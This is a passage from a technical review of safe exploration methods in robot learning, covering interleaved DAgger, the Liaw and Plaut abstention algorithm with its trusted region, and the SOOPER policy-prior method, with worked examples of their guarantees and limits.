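In the racing test, the benefit came from the training data, because a learner that behaved better early on gave DAgger different states to label. Cao and Borrelli took the final data from one interleaved run and trained an ordinary cloned policy on it from scratch. This policy violated the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for a policy trained the same way on data from a plain cloning run. The second rate is twice that of the original cloned policies, so retraining adds a lot of variation, but the gap between 13 and 110 is still large.

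The test therefore relied on an expert who could label new states, although this expert was a program whose labels were easy to get. Learning also wasn't safe. When the researchers tested the networks alone during training, nearly every episode before round 90 ended in a violation with every method. With interleaving, violations stopped after round 230.

The designers also need to know the safe actions in every training state, which takes an accurate model of the robot. If their map puts the edge 20 centimetres too far out, the network will learn to drive over it, and there will be no filter to stop it at deployment. Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback because their guarantee covers only the training states, but a filter built from the same wrong map would also let the robot drive over the edge.

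### Learning when to do nothing

Both of these methods need a model of the dynamics. Liaw and Plaut assume instead that the learner already has a policy that works in familiar situations and that doing nothing is always safe. At each step the learner sees an input $x$ (a list of $n$ numbers) and either follows the policy ("commits") or abstains. Abstaining earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

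The distance of $x$ from zero measures how unfamiliar the situation is. At zero, the policy earns a positive reward, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. This assumption is similar to local generalization, but it applies to the rewards of one fixed policy rather than an expert's answers. The learner observes a noisy reward when it commits and nothing when it abstains. Regret compares it with a learner that knows when committing is better than abstaining.

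Liaw and Plaut first prove that a careless start can make expected regret infinite. Suppose the distance $\|x\|$ is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is $1 - \|x\|$, a learner that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret, and nothing it does later can make up for that. Whenever the average distance is infinite, some reward function causes the same problem. Abstaining for a fixed number of steps first doesn't help, and neither does committing with a small fixed probability. Standard algorithms for such problems fail here because they start by trying every action.

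The theorem requires an infinite expected loss, which is an extreme condition. Replacing a robot costs a finite amount, so the expected loss from one careless step on the platform is finite. In practice, a learner should check how unfamiliar a situation is before it experiments.

Caution fails if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a learner has $T$ steps and every input $x$ has $\|x\| = T$. In one world, committing always earns 1. In the other, it earns $1 - L\|x\|$. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner can't tell beforehand which world it is in. Committing even once loses $LT-1$ in the bad world, and never committing gives up $T$ in the good one. With $L=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the learner's regret averaged over the two worlds is at least about 5,000, whatever it does. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

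### The trusted region

Between these extremes, some inputs are familiar enough to learn from. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. It sets up a trusted region that contains every input within a distance of $\ln T$ from zero. It abstains on practically everything outside.
2. It divides the region into cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and records the average reward from its commits in each cube.
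3. It commits in a cube unless the average reward, plus an allowance for noise and for differences within the cube, is below zero. It then abstains in that cube for good.

With a million steps and one number per input, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,800 intervals of length 0.01.

For independent inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, with noise level $\sigma$, the expected regret is of order

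$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\cdot P\big(\|x\| \ge \ln T\big).$$

The first term covers mistakes inside the trusted region, and the second covers opportunities the learner misses outside it. If one input in a thousand lies outside, the second term is 1,000 over a million steps.

Both terms grow more slowly than $T$, but the first is large for runs of ordinary length. If $L + \sigma^2 = 1$ and the omitted constant is also 1, the first term is about 1.9 million for a million steps with $n = 1$. A learner that always abstains gives up at most 1 million over the same run. The guarantee improves on always abstaining only after about 25 million steps with $n = 1$, or about $10^{20}$ steps with $n = 2$.

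The algorithm is also less cautious inside the region than its name suggests. It always commits the first time it reaches a cube there, because it has no evidence against a cube it has never tried. It is protected because one mistake inside the region can lose only about $L \ln T$, or 13.8 for a million steps with $L=1$. But the size of the region doesn't depend on $L$, so if $L$ is 1,000, the learner takes the same first steps and can lose about 13,800 on one of them. A longer planned run makes the region larger, so the learner accepts larger single losses.

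In this model, a mistake reduces reward but doesn't affect later inputs, even if the robot falls. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given loss stops being irreparable in their model once $T$ is large enough, and they suggest studying states the agent can't leave in later work. If part of the platform's edge lay inside the trusted region, the algorithm would drive the robot over it to observe the result.

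The designers have to know $L$ and the noise level. If they set $L$ too low, the learner can lose far more in the trusted region than they planned for. The distance measure is just as important, because if it places the edge close to familiar positions, the edge falls inside the trusted region. Abstaining also has to be safe everywhere, which is usually true for a parked robot but not for a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

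### A cautious policy that takes over

A fallback can be more useful than doing nothing. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy that can already do the task, if not very well. This policy can come from recorded data or from training in an imperfect simulator. SOOPER is a form of reinforcement learning, so it needs a reward and a separate measure of cost, and it aims for the best safe policy instead of copying an expert.

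The designers set a budget $d$ for the expected cost of an episode. Before each action, the learner estimates how much the rest of the episode would cost if it took that action and then followed the prior policy. It adds a penalty for every step where its model of the environment is uncertain, which gives a pessimistic estimate $Q$. The learner acts by itself only if

$$(\text{cost so far}) + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

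where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, as in Kosoy's bound. Otherwise the prior policy takes over.

Ignoring the discount, suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 3. A shortcut has a predicted cost of 4 and an uncertainty penalty of 2. The total is 9, so the robot takes the shortcut. If the prediction were less certain and the penalty were 4, the total would be 11 and the prior policy would take the usual route.

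The model is a collection of neural networks, and their disagreement measures its uncertainty. Each real episode adds data, which reduces the uncertainty and lets the learner go further before the prior policy takes over. Between episodes, the learner practises inside the model, with a bonus for visiting uncertain states. A practice run ends when the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would then earn. This rewards the learner for finding safe routes that avoid a takeover whenever those routes earn more. In two tasks, a version without these early endings kept incurring high safety costs.

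### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. This limits the risk during learning, unlike a guarantee that covers only the finished policy.

However, the budget limits only the average cost. Suppose a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.01. Without discounting, the budget allows a 1 per cent chance of a fall in each episode, which gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one fall in a hundred episodes. Discounting weakens the protection further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 200 counts as a cost of only 0.13. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

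The theorem also requires a great deal of pessimism. It multiplies the model's uncertainty by a factor that contains $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the number of state variables and the inverse of the noise in the environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and all other constants set to 1, this factor is 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step then adds about 3 to the estimated cost. In the experiments, the researchers can adjust this factor.

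A second theorem limits the reward lost during learning. Over $N$ episodes, regret relative to the best safe policy is of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and itself grows with $N$. The regret per episode goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Very smooth dynamics can meet this condition, but rougher ones may not. Earlier methods often explored first without regard to reward, so they could promise good performance only at the end.

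### How pessimism affects learning

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy with the wrong physics and then let SOOPER continue with the right physics. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five. It also performed at least as well as every other method that kept to the budget.

The test was repeated on a real remote-controlled car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and met the cost limit throughout. This is some of the most direct evidence for safe learning on real hardware, though it comes from a small task and few repetitions.

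Wendl and colleagues tested the effect of pessimism on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole without leaving a permitted range. When they increased the penalty for uncertainty, the learner kept to its budget more consistently but earned slightly less reward, because a more pessimistic learner hands over control earlier and sees less of the environment. The paper shows this as learning curves for a single task, so it is hard to say how many extra episodes a cautious learner would need on other tasks.

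The prior policy's level of caution seemed to matter less for final performance. In a navigation task, SOOPER started from three prior policies with different levels of caution and reached near-optimal performance from each. Another experiment compared the prior policy with a fallback that only applied the brakes. Braking kept the cost within the budget, but the learner improved more slowly. Learners that started from scratch didn't master the task within 200 episodes, so an existing policy is useful as a guide as well as a fallback.

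### If the prior policy or the model is wrong

SOOPER's guarantee requires a prior policy that keeps to the budget under every model the designers consider plausible at the start. The prior policy's expected cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. A policy cloned from the operator's recordings may fail the second condition near the edge, which the recordings don't cover.

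An accurate model would predict this, and the prior policy would take over earlier. But the networks in the ensemble can all make the same error, as with EnsembleDAgger, and the prior policy then takes over too late. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the true dynamics lie within the model's predicted uncertainty.

The experiments suggest that SOOPER can tolerate some error. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to a quarter of the largest possible action, which were absent from the prior policies' training, and SOOPER still stayed within its budget. They attribute this to the prior policies being conservative.

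SOOPER also needs a reset after every episode, and Wendl and colleagues describe learning from a single run without resets as an open problem. Someone could drive the warehouse robot back to its starting position after each trip, as long as it hasn't fallen.
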